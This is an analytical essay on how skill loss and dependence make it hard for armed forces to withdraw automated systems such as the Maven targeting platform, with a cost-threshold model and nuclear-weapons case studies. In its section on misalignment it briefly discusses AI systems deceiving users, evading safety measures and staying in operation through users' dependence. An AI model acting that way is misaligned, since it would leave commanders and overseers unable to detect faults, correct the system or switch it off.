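# Skill Loss and Dependence as Barriers to Reversing Military Automation

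## What it takes to reverse military automation

Military automation is the use of machines for tasks, or parts of tasks, that soldiers, sailors and aircrew used to do, such as working out a ship's position, landing an aircraft or finding targets in satellite images. Reversing it means withdrawing the machine from the task. An armed force might want to do so because the machine makes too many mistakes, or because an enemy has learned to deceive it. By then, the people who once did the work may have lost the skill or left the service, and their successors may never have learned it. The lack of skilled people can force the service to keep using a machine that nobody trusts much, and redesigning the machine will not restore the lost skill.

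The US Army, for example, has automated part of its targeting with Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that combines satellite images and other sensor data, highlights possible targets for analysts to check, and sends each proposed strike up the chain of command for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) followed the 18th Airborne Corps as it developed the system through a series of exercises. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. Exercises lack many of the difficulties of war, so the comparison may overstate how well the software performs. But Central Command has since used Maven in war, generating and ranking roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to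 *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the number of targets struck in the first 38 days at more than 13,000.

A commander in such a campaign would have grounds to distrust the system. In the corps's own evaluations, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry, who cite these figures, add that nobody outside the program can say whether the gap has closed since. The platform now includes large language models, which the think tank CNAS (2026) warns fail in novel ways, are open to hacking and have deceived users in demonstrations.

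The commander can order the system off, but the cell then has 20 people for work that once took 2,000, and some of them may never have built a target list without the software. Anyone who joined the 2003 cell at twenty is now over forty and has quite possibly left the Army.

### Stopping a machine and withdrawing it

An override stops or corrects a single action while the system stays in service. A revocation withdraws the system's permission to do the task, either for a long period or permanently. After a revocation, people may take up the work again (a rollback), a different machine may take it over (a substitution), or the force may leave it undone.

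A military can change what a weapon is permitted to do without changing its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, an Anduril drone that can carry out a whole attack unaided. Anduril's chief executive explained in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. A military that had let such drones choose their own targets could revoke that permission and keep flying them, provided it had enough operators to make those decisions.

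US policy provides for override in some detail. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, an operator-supervised weapon must let its operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. Its controls must include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Outside a few exempt classes, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The directive has no matching procedure for withdrawing that approval. It requires training in what the weapon can and cannot do, but it does not require anyone to stay able to do the job without it. (In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so the 2023 wording may not be the last.)

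Even an override depends on the operator noticing that something is wrong. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

Switching off a military system leaves its work still to be done. Unless someone or something else takes over, a force can keep the system off only for as long as it can go without the work. That could be forever for software that formats briefing slides, but it might be a few hours for a targeting system in the second week of a war. An off switch therefore gives a commander an override, perhaps a long one, but revocation requires a force that can cope without the system. The number of people who would have to cope without such a system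 has grown quickly. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) reported 20,000 active Maven users in May 2025, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the later figure at roughly 80,000, relying on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

### The parts of a manual fallback

Rolling back an automated system requires a manual fallback, which is everything people need to do the task without the system. It has six parts: skilled people, enough of them, instruments, written procedures, teachers and recent practice. Having more of one part does little to make up for lacking another, so losing any one can block a rollback.

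To work without its software, a targeting cell needs analysts who can tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck in an image that no algorithm has marked. It also needs enough of them. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) favor using AI to make headquarters smaller, but they concede that spare people help a headquarters survive a severed network link or the loss of a section chief in mid-crisis. A cell of 20 people, even if all are experts, has nobody spare to do the software's work by hand.

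Returning to manual methods takes equipment and data as well as skill, which is easy to overlook. A navigator who turns to the stars when satellite navigation fails needs a sextant, an almanac and an accurate clock. Targeting analysts need data. Probasco found that without Maven, the Army units that coordinate artillery and air strikes have no easy access to images and sensor data from commercial and military satellites. If the platform is switched off, even a highly skilled analyst may have nothing to analyze.

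Written procedures probably survive better at the top of an organization than at the bottom. Joint doctrine still calls for positive identification of a target, an estimate of collateral damage and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Local routines determine who collects the data, who asks whose permission and who matches the munition to the target. Maven's software now handles much of this. A unit that never wrote down its older routine, or threw it away, would have to invent a new one under pressure.

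Once the skilled people have gone, reversing automation depends on whether the force can find teachers. Surviving expertise means the practitioners, instructors and materials, inside or outside the force, from which people can relearn a dropped skill. A few retired analysts might be enough to restart a course. If no one who has done the work is left and there is no record of how they did it, the force has to rediscover the method before it can train anybody.

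An inventory of people and materials will not show whether a unit has practiced recently. A unit may have its analysts, images and written procedures and still fail on the first day because its members have not worked together by hand for years. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) points to new research suggesting that relying on AI for a task can erode a person's own ability to do it. Reid's *What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (2026) urges commanders to decide which tasks their soldiers must be able to do without machines, and then to train and assess them on those tasks. Assessment matters as much as training because a commander who has never watched the staff work by hand can only guess how well they would do.

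### Why people can no longer do the task

At least four different causes can make a staff fail at something an earlier staff did well, and each needs a different remedy, though the natural assumption is that the skill has been lost.

Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of use. In this case, the people who had the skill are still in their posts, and practice may bring it back. An analyst who arrived after Maven never learned the skill and needs the whole course, which is possible only if someone can still teach it.

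A force may also have cut the posts or scrapped the equipment, though the people who remain may be as skilled as ever. Even if all 20 people in the cell were veterans of 2003 in perfect practice, the cell would still be 1,980 people short. Retraining cannot fix that shortage, and recruiting takes money as well as time.

Finally, the task may be one that no person could do at the required speed or scale, or as safely as the machine. Kahn describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a carrier catapult launch. The flight computer sets the aircraft's attitude for clearing the deck, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. No amount of practice would make manual control the better choice, so it would be odd to call this a lost skill.

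The boundary is less clear when the difficulty is scale. Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. A cell of 20 could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time, which seems far too little. A cell of 2,000 could give each one two person-hours. Coordinating that many people would be a serious problem in itself, but part of what looks like a superhuman task is a shortage of staff. When the difficulty is speed, extra staff do not help if a decision must be made faster than any person can make it.

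Evidence about one of these problems may not apply to the others. A finding that old skills return after a few days of practice is encouraging about skill decay, but it has little relevance to recruits who never had the skill and none to posts that no longer exist.

### When revocation is worth its cost

Suppose the force can still do the task by hand after a fashion. Whether it should withdraw the system then depends on a comparison. Revoke when

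**H > (Va − Vm) + C**

Here H is the expected harm of leaving the system in place. Va is the military value of doing the task with the system, Vm is the value of doing it by hand over the same period, and C is the expense and disruption of changing over. The right-hand side is what the force loses by revoking the system, which is the performance it gives up plus C.

H is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 400 adds 40. Va must exclude any failure already included in H, so that the same misdirected strike isn't counted twice. Because people also hit the wrong buildings, H should include only the harm beyond what manual work would cause.

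The numbers in this example are illustrative, and their units are arbitrary. When a force's staff is in good practice, Va is 100, Vm is 80 and C is 5, so the threshold is (100 − 80) + 5 = 25. After some years of heavy reliance on the system, Vm has dropped to 30, and C has risen to 15 because the force would now have to recruit and retrain. The threshold is then (100 − 30) + 15 = 85. If H is 40 in both cases, the force withdraws the system in the first case and keeps it in the second, even though the system is equally dangerous in both. Of the 60-point increase in the threshold, 50 points come from worse manual performance and 10 from higher changeover costs.

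An upgrade to the machine can raise the threshold this far without any skill loss. If manual skill stays at 80 and an upgrade raises Va to 160, the threshold is again 85. A 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base suggests how wide the gap between a machine and experienced planners can be. Richards and Arrington report that an AI system produced courses of action in less than a minute, with a rating of 97 percent viable, while the human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. The vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, so the figures overstate how well the system would perform with raw data. An observer who saw only the high threshold might blame deskilling when the machine had improved, and prescribe practice, which can restore Vm but does not change Va.

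H is usually the hardest term to estimate, and the Pentagon has weakened its ability to estimate it. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2025 the Defense Secretary cut the staff of the department's operational test office roughly in half, and that the office then dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. Without independent test results, a commander has trouble showing that H has passed 25, let alone 85.

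For substitution, the value of the replacement machine takes the place of Vm. A replacement worth 90 that costs 10 to install gives a threshold of (100 − 90) + 10 = 20, regardless of how much manual skill remains. H should then include only the harms that the replacement avoids, because exchanging one model for another with the same flaw gains nothing. The Pentagon chose substitution in 2026, when its dispute with the AI company Anthropic led to the removal of Anthropic's model Claude. The number of approved vendors of advanced models on the Pentagon's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight.

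All of this assumes that the force survives the changeover, so revocation has a second condition, that retraining must take less time than the enemy allows. If the earlier force with a threshold of 85 can use retraining to raise Vm from 30 in the first period to 60 in the second, its threshold over both periods is 70 + 40 + 15 = 125. An H of 65 per period, 130 in all, is then enough to justify revocation, although 65 is well below the single-period threshold. A longer horizon favors revocation, but the force still has to survive the first period with Vm at 30.

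A military may have years to reverse automation in peacetime but much less time in war. In the Iran campaign, a staff that needed three months to relearn manual targeting would have finished well after the 38 days in which the US military struck its 13,000 targets. New staff take longer still if they need security clearances. Kane and Chaudhry put the wait for a newly hired engineer at most of a year. Replacing one system with another can also be slow. Authorizing a single system for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and in a mid-2026 survey no Pentagon decision-maker reported a time under six months. Senior officials can waive some of these steps in an emergency, but an analyst still needs weeks to learn to read an image, so a commander with good reason to withdraw a system may have to keep using it until the fighting stops.

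## The view that dependence leaves commanders no way back

On the most pessimistic view of military automation, a force can keep full authority to withdraw a system but depend on it too much to do so. The force loses the option without anyone deciding to give it up, through choices that each look sensible at the time, such as buying a better machine or closing a course that few people seem to need. By the time commanders have a reason to withdraw the system, the force is in a war that it cannot fight manually.

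### How the price of going back rises

Each step of the argument raises the revocation threshold, (Va − Vm) + C. The table below starts with the well-practiced force from the earlier example. The later figures are illustrative, and only the direction of change matters.

| Stage | Va | Vm | C | Threshold for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in good practice | 100 | 80 | 5 | 25 |
| The machine improves | 120 | 80 | 5 | 45 |
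| Staff stop practicing | 120 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| The force cuts courses and posts | 120 | 40 | 15 | 95 |
| Recruits never learn the task | 120 | 20 | 30 | 130 |
| Plans assume the machine | 200 | 20 | 30 | 210 |

Dependence begins when a machine does a task better than people can. An enemy's machines also make a human staff less useful, even if it is as skilled as ever. Building 50 good targets a day helps less once the enemy moves its guns every hour. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states without a sudden AI takeover. They expect states that rely on humans for defense to fall behind states that hand more power to AI.

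Staff then stop practicing, because manual drill takes time away from training on the system they expect to use in war. Once nobody practices, the instructors seem like a needless expense, and the service cuts them. It may even do so before the machine is ready. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment." When people expect a machine to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in the human skill, and the resulting shortage makes the machine more necessary. They are writing about the civilian economy, but a service deciding whether to fund a course in reading satellite images faces much the same incentive.

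Recruits who arrive after the cuts never learn the task, so switching back would also require whole courses to teach them. Emelia Probasco, whose 2024 study recorded how much 20 people could do with Maven, turned to the possible harms in *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs. According to CSET, the Georgetown research center where Probasco works, the essay is about how growing AI use affects military decision-making and human judgment as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training. For this argument, AI in training is more worrying than AI in operations, because training is where recruits would otherwise learn the manual method.

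Planners can raise the threshold further without changing the software. If a corps buys ammunition and positions its artillery expecting 1,000 targets a day, and a manual cell supplies 50, most of the guns have nothing to fire at. The system's value now includes the work of every unit that relies on it, so Va rises to 200 in the last row even though the system itself has not improved.

On this view, war then removes the remaining way out. The argument depends on the harm from lost capability jumping once the loss is large enough to cause defeat. A force that loses a fifth of a vital capability may just fight a longer war, but one that loses nine-tenths of it, as in the last row, may be beaten before retraining has properly begun. The harm from revocation then includes all the harm of losing the war. Higher stakes alone would not be enough, because if war multiplied every term by five, including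 the harm done by a faulty system, the comparison would come out as it did in peacetime.

### Taking over out of practice

The core of the problem predates modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator steps in when something goes wrong. She observed that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they do not know how to automate.

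An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. Physical skills, especially timing, deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may perform like a novice. He will also struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from his own corrections. He usually takes over when the process is already misbehaving, so he needs more skill than normal even though his own has declined.

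An operator who suddenly has to take over also lacks a sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who must act at once has no time to do this.

Much of this concerns sudden takeovers, which are closer to overrides than to revocations. A commander who plans to withdraw a system can choose the time and brief the staff. But Bainbridge also reported a slower problem that applies directly to revocation. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, raising concern that the plants were "riding on their skills," which later generations could not be expected to have. She thought classroom teaching would not fill the gap, because people understand and remember little of what they never use. A military could therefore seem able to return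 to manual control for as long as its manually trained officers serve, and then lose that ability within a few postings.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely intervene. Budget pressure is likely to reduce that training, since manual drills are hardest to justify for a system that almost never fails.

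Bainbridge's paper is a five-page review of other people's studies, and it gives no rate at which skills fade. Unlike the chemistry in an industrial plant, an enemy's tactics change to defeat the operator, so an old military skill may go out of date as well as fade.

### Who would notice that something was wrong

Dependence may also hide some of automation's harm from commanders, which would delay revocation even if revocation became no harder. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, calls the loss of moral skills "moral deskilling." For a soldier, these skills include judging when force is justified, against whom and how much. Vallor, a philosopher, follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire such skills only through repeated practice, guided by someone who already has them. Soldiers don't get that practice if machines make the decisions.

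Vallor argues that keeping a human supervisor does not solve this, because supervising a decision takes a much narrower set of skills than making it. Supervisors may have only a fraction of a second to veto a weapon's choice and may have to watch dozens or hundreds of drones at once. One of her examples is an algorithm from West Point that ranked the members of a terrorist network as targets and tended to choose mid-level lieutenants over top commanders. Its developers suggested that it might do better than human analysts. An officer would need years of experience making such choices to overrule it competently, and no officer could get that experience if the algorithm always made the choices.

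Vallor's main concern is the standing of soldiers as professionals with moral obligations, and she would regret its loss even if machines made better decisions. Revocation raises a more practical problem, because a cell that goes back to manual targeting must again decide whom to kill, and so needs moral skills as much as technical ones. Vallor doubts that simulators have enough moral gravity to teach moral skills. If she is right, retraining would restore only part of what the force had lost.

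Other writers describe the same inability to notice errors in different settings. Bainbridge doubted that an unskilled operator could monitor a machine properly. As *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains her point, such a person would not know what to look for. She added that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that people who delegate enough decisions may lose the ability to recognize bad advice, and so delegate more. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) discuss the threat to senior commanders' *coup d'œil*, Clausewitz's term for the ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. They argue that this ability develops through practice and that automation bias replaces it with deference. They also warn that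 when everyone relies on the same models, fewer people can see what those models miss.

Suppose a system's true H is 150 and the threshold for withdrawal is 95. The force should withdraw the system, but if the staff can recognize only a third of its errors, the commander sees an H of 50 and keeps it. Dependence has then raised the threshold and kept the commander from seeing that H exceeds it.

None of these writers measures how much judgment a military staff has lost. Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question and depends on how they use it. She points out that computers have freed many workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. A targeting officer who no longer sorts images by hand might likewise have more time to think about whether a strike is right. That probably depends on whether the force uses the saved time for deliberation or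 for more strikes.

### From weak armies to weak societies

Writers on AI risk have applied similar reasoning to whole societies. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists "human enfeeblement," in which AI makes people physically or mentally weaker, as a separate type of risk. It calls for agreed measures of abilities such as attention span and numeracy, so that people would notice a widespread decline.

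*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes people gradually becoming dependent on AI, with no coup by machines. People give AI the problems that are too fast or complex for them to handle. This makes the world faster and more complex, until the only workable response is more AI. In war, automated systems speed up combat until people can no longer follow it, and militaries come under pressure to hand more decisions to AI. In the paper's fictional account of such a war, military leaders would prefer less automation on all sides but do not trust their enemies to hold back.

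Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such leaders might accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction if they thought that refraining from more autonomous weapons meant a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If the weapons would guarantee victory as long as they stayed under control, the gamble makes sense only if extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 ÷ 0.10). Most outsiders would surely put the ratio much higher, but a government that sees defeat as the end of its nation might not. The example is about adopting weapons, but a force deciding whether to withdraw them would face the same gamble with less manual skill to fall back on.

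Kulveit and colleagues focus more on governments' need for people than on skill. A government that relies on soldiers and police cannot antagonize them too much, because they can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Automation weakens this check. It may also remove the soldiers most likely to object to a dangerous system. More broadly, the paper concludes that such changes across economies, cultures and states could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

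The claim about a targeting cell can be much narrower than that. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The military argument does not need this assumption. In the table, the threshold rises by 185 points, and only 20 of those come from a better machine. The other 165 come from neglecting the manual alternative and building plans around the system, both of which could continue even if AI stopped improving.

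### When the system may be misaligned

A misaligned system pursues goals its users did not intend. The possibility of misalignment makes dependence more dangerous because the evidence for it may stay ambiguous for a long time. If a targeting system keeps ranking one kind of building too high, the cause could be poor training data, enemy deception or an unintended goal. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a sufficiently clever system might deceive people about its methods and evade safety measures undetected.

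When the evidence is ambiguous, a higher threshold means a commander must be more certain that a system is misaligned before withdrawing it. Suppose that a misaligned system would do 1,000 units of harm if left in place. A force with a threshold of 25 should withdraw it once the probability of misalignment passes 2.5 percent. At a threshold of 210, the probability must pass 21 percent. A few unexplained strikes might persuade a careful commander that the probability is 10 percent, which is more than enough to justify withdrawal at a threshold of 25 but far too low at 210. The commander can wait for better evidence, but meanwhile the system keeps operating and the staff get further out of practice.

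Dependence also gives bargaining power to whoever controls the system. Leaving aside any harm the system does, the most a force would concede to keep it is what the force would lose without it, which is also the threshold. A supplier threatening to cut off a force with a threshold of 25 has little leverage. If the threshold were 210, the supplier could demand much higher prices or a say in how the force uses the system. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic arose from the company's attempts to enforce limits on the use of Claude. More approved vendors should reduce each vendor's leverage, provided the force can switch between them.

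An enemy able to block the system would have similar leverage, and so might the system itself. A misaligned AI that aimed to stay in operation would not need to threaten anyone if its users already could not do without it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, caution that a capable AI will not necessarily seek power or resist intervention. But dependence would protect a dangerous system even if the system were entirely passive. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly expect that once AIs are embedded in power grids and the internet, many people may not want the AIs to be easy to deactivate, because that would make the service less reliable.

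### Whether a high enough price removes the option

One objection is that dependence makes revocation difficult but not impossible. The commander can still give the order, and the staff can still do the work, though badly. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about society, arguing that delegating authority to AI does not by itself disempower people, who may keep their decision rights, their replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Even Vallor calls a wholesale reversal of military automation theoretically possible, though she thinks it "of questionable utility" as a proposal because automated methods are so expedient.

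Defenders of the pessimistic view can reply that the consequences of withdrawing a system may be so bad that nobody will accept them. If withdrawing the targeting system would lose the campaign, a general is free to withdraw it only in the sense that he is free to surrender. His superiors would probably countermand the order, and his staff, knowing the consequences, might be slow to carry it out.

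The reply holds for most harms but fails for the largest ones. A commander facing defeat will keep a system that wastes ammunition, and probably one that hits the wrong building more often than people would. But if the system is firing on its own side's troops in large numbers, or looks likely to set off a nuclear exchange, defeat may be less harmful than keeping it, and the force should withdraw it however dependent it is. Commanders can sometimes limit the damage from withdrawal by revoking the system for one function or in one theater and accepting a local setback. "No way back" is therefore too strong in general. It is more defensible to say that dependence rules out revocation for a wide middle range of harms, which are bad enough that a force with a good fallback would act but not as bad as losing. In the table, that range runs from 25 to 210.

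How wide the range is in practice depends on several premises, including that armed forces are becoming dependent. The evidence for that is mixed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires adopting frontier models within 30 days of release, and Maven has spread quickly. But Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, sees little sign of a revolution in white-collar automation at the Pentagon. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks that the US military must overcome. Kane and Chaudhry warn that without more investment in people and infrastructure, adoption will stay confined to a few early-adopter offices. Dependence may therefore be deep in targeting, while most headquarters could still do their paperwork by hand.

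The argument also assumes that unused skills fade quickly and return slowly compared with the time a force has to prepare. People may resist losing their skills more than this assumes. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Even if a whole generation loses a skill, surviving teachers or a replacement machine may still offer a way back.

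The hardest premise to test is that a force working by hand would lose the war. Much depends on the enemy, who may rely just as heavily on automation and may also have lost the use of it. Against such an enemy, a staff with mediocre manual skills might be good enough.

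## The views that skills can be rebuilt or machines replaced

Two groups accept that armed forces lose skills to automation but are more hopeful about the consequences. Advocates of rebuilding think a force can recover a lost skill if it is willing to spend the money and wait. Advocates of substitution think a force should replace a bad machine with a better one instead of recovering the skill.

### Relearning as a delay and a cost

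On the rebuilding view, a force whose staff can no longer do the work manually is like any other organization that lacks trained staff. It must find instructors, set up a course and accept poor work for a while. Skill loss lowers Vm and raises C in the revocation threshold, but only until the force has retrained.

The force also has advantages that the inventors of the manual method lacked. It knows the task is possible, because the 2003 cell planned an air campaign without Maven. It probably has old manuals and can find people who remember the method. Maven spread recently enough that a fifty-year-old retired major who built target lists without it could teach for another fifteen years. There are also precedents. The US Navy, for example, resumed teaching celestial navigation after dropping it.

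The argument that skills can be rebuilt is strongest where a skill disappeared because a service stopped paying for training, since the service can reopen the course by funding it again.

### Copying a bomb from a diagram

Nuclear weapons are a demanding test of this view, because governments have spent enormous sums trying to reproduce a skill that other people already had. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked whether the world could forget how to build them. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but few could explain how. Even if written records survive, tacit knowledge can be lost when the last people who have it die, and MacKenzie and Spinardi see no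 reason in principle why recreating it should be easier than creating it was.

The study, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws partly on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of US weapons laboratories. They said that a new designer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried and failed to put everything designers knew into a classified textbook. Some of them were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress how much depended on their judgment.

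But the history of the bomb's spread supports the same conclusion. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Even with Stalin's full backing, Soviet scientists needed four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had spent on the original. Britain had more help, because over twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Some of them compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid most of the laboratory work, but Britain still took five years. Its engineers never learned to cast the explosive charges around the core in exactly the right shape, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

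These times make design skill look harder to acquire than it is, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. And both countries succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the first tests of every overseas program seem to have worked. They also give three reasons not to exaggerate the problem, all of which help the rebuilding view:

- Later programs knew that a bomb was feasible. Hiroshima turned a modest Soviet research effort into a top priority, and Britain's test in 1952 weakened the belief in France that only a superpower could manage it.
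- Related work can supply some of the skill. Nuclear power stations employ people who know how to handle uranium and plutonium, and armor-piercing munitions require similar expertise in explosives.
- A country content with a crude weapon might be able to take a shorter route than any of the known programs.

A staff relearning manual targeting would have similar advantages. It could borrow people who interpret satellite images for intelligence agencies or commercial firms, and begin with ten well-checked targets a day instead of a thousand. Interpreting images is also surely easier to learn than designing warheads.

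A harder problem for the rebuilding view is that a force must first notice that it needs to relearn something. In 1958 the United States voluntarily paused nuclear testing for three years. Weapons designers came to trust their computer programs more, especially as senior colleagues left. One recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left." An underground test later showed that the designers had severely underestimated the effects of aging on the weapons, which cast doubt on much of the stockpile. Until that test, they would have had little reason to think that their judgment needed attention.

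### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead that US submarines carry on Trident missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s and dismantled the production facilities except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. A GAO audit, *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The agency faced the same problem as a force that has lost its manual experts, although no machine had taken over the work of its staff.

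NNSA saw the danger and planned to open a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, experiment at the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an easier material as a backup. The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules. The agency moved the pilot plant's money to other warheads for a time. It also dropped the backup, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its review of an earlier refurbishment, the agency had warned that this assumption is often wrong.

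In March 2007 the agency discovered problems in the final batches. It made Fogbank a priority across its laboratories and plants, in an effort called Code Blue, but the first refurbished warhead wasn't ready until September 2008, a year late. GAO put the overrun at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to fixing production and $23 million to developing a backup material after all. The other $24 million paid to keep the assembly plant on standby and its technicians in practice.

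The outcome mostly supports the view that skills can be rebuilt. The agency recovered a process that hardly anyone still understood, and the overrun was small for a program with cost estimates in the billions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces answers in which NNSA denied ever losing the recipe and rated the new Fogbank at least as good as the old. The agency was defending its reputation, but it admitted that losing experienced staff had complicated the work. Some documents evidently survived, since The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites a 2009 Los Alamos article reporting that staff had reconstructed the process from historical records.

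Sources disagree about how much of the trouble came from lost skill. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames poor planning and management at least as much as lost skill. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further and concludes that the agency only had to give the work some emphasis. GAO's findings support the criticism of management, since the new plant's one-year delay was almost exactly as long as the warhead's. But Fogbank received plenty of emphasis under Code Blue, and the problem remained after six months.

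The one-year delay was also only part of the recovery time, because the original plan already allowed several years. NNSA began the program in 2000 and was making usable Fogbank by spring 2008. The Navy could wait, and replaced aging parts in its old warheads in the meantime. A staff that has to relearn targeting during a 38-day campaign has no comparable reserve, although it would not have to build a factory first.

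Better records would probably have helped. Workers at Rocky Flats, a closed plant that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, documented every process in detail, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still uses those documents to guide its work. Before software takes over the job of building target lists, an army could likewise record how its best analysts do it. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, those records would preserve only part of the skill.

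Arms control experts have debated whether a country should rely on relearning lost skills for its security. Under a proposal called virtual deterrence, states that had given up nuclear weapons would deter one another through their ability to rebuild them in a crisis. Ford, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, objects that relearning weapons design after a long absence can be very hard. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the same difficulty as an aid to disarmament. In its framework, disarmament becomes hard to reverse when tacit knowledge erodes and the surrounding network of materials, competencies and institutions breaks down. A military's ability to fall back on manual operation could disappear in much the same way, and a new training course would restore only some of it.

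### Replacing one machine with another

On the substitution view, even successful retraining aims at the wrong goal, because it produces staff who work at human speed. The retired US general David Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan predict in the Foreign Affairs essay *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose."

Petraeus and Flanagan draw much of their evidence from Ukraine, where operators launch drones knowing that the enemy will jam or spoof the control link within minutes. When that happens, the drones increasingly fall back on their own software, and the operator cannot take over because he cannot reach them. Petraeus and Flanagan expect formations of such machines to coordinate attacks in less time than a staff needs to draw up options and brief a commander. The commander would make the important choices beforehand, setting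 the area, the time limit and the permitted targets. He might, for instance, require human confirmation for any target within 500 meters of a hospital or school.

Petraeus and Flanagan do not discuss what to do if such a system proves untrustworthy. But if they are right about speed, going back to manual control would lose the battle, so the commander would need a repaired machine or a replacement. Repairs can be quick. Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, whereas NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine. A force might be able to revise a faulty program several times before it could train its first class of manual analysts.

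The fighting so far gives limited support to the prediction that forces operating at human speed will lose. Thousands of drones can find and strike targets without continuous control, but people steer millions of others. Petraeus and Flanagan describe a Ukrainian assault near Kharkiv in December 2024, reportedly the first offensive operation to use only unmanned systems. People controlled those machines, watching shared video feeds and timing their actions by hand, and the assault opened the way for infantry to take the ground. Petraeus and Flanagan would also leave some decisions to people, including when to escalate and whether a strike serves the war's political aims, so a force following their advice would still need officers with practiced judgment.

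Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, sought substitutes for Claude because he worried about relying on a single supplier. Ma (2026) reports his account in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified settings. After the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael feared that in the next such raid the software might go down or refuse an instruction, leaving troops at risk. He turned to OpenAI and xAI and sought to bring in Google, all on the same terms. "I need redundancy," he said, though the plan would leave the Pentagon just as dependent on AI models as before.

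For buying military AI, the Carnegie Endowment similarly recommends investing in small, specialized firms, including foreign ones, and quickly rejecting whatever fails. A force with several working products can discard one and use another.

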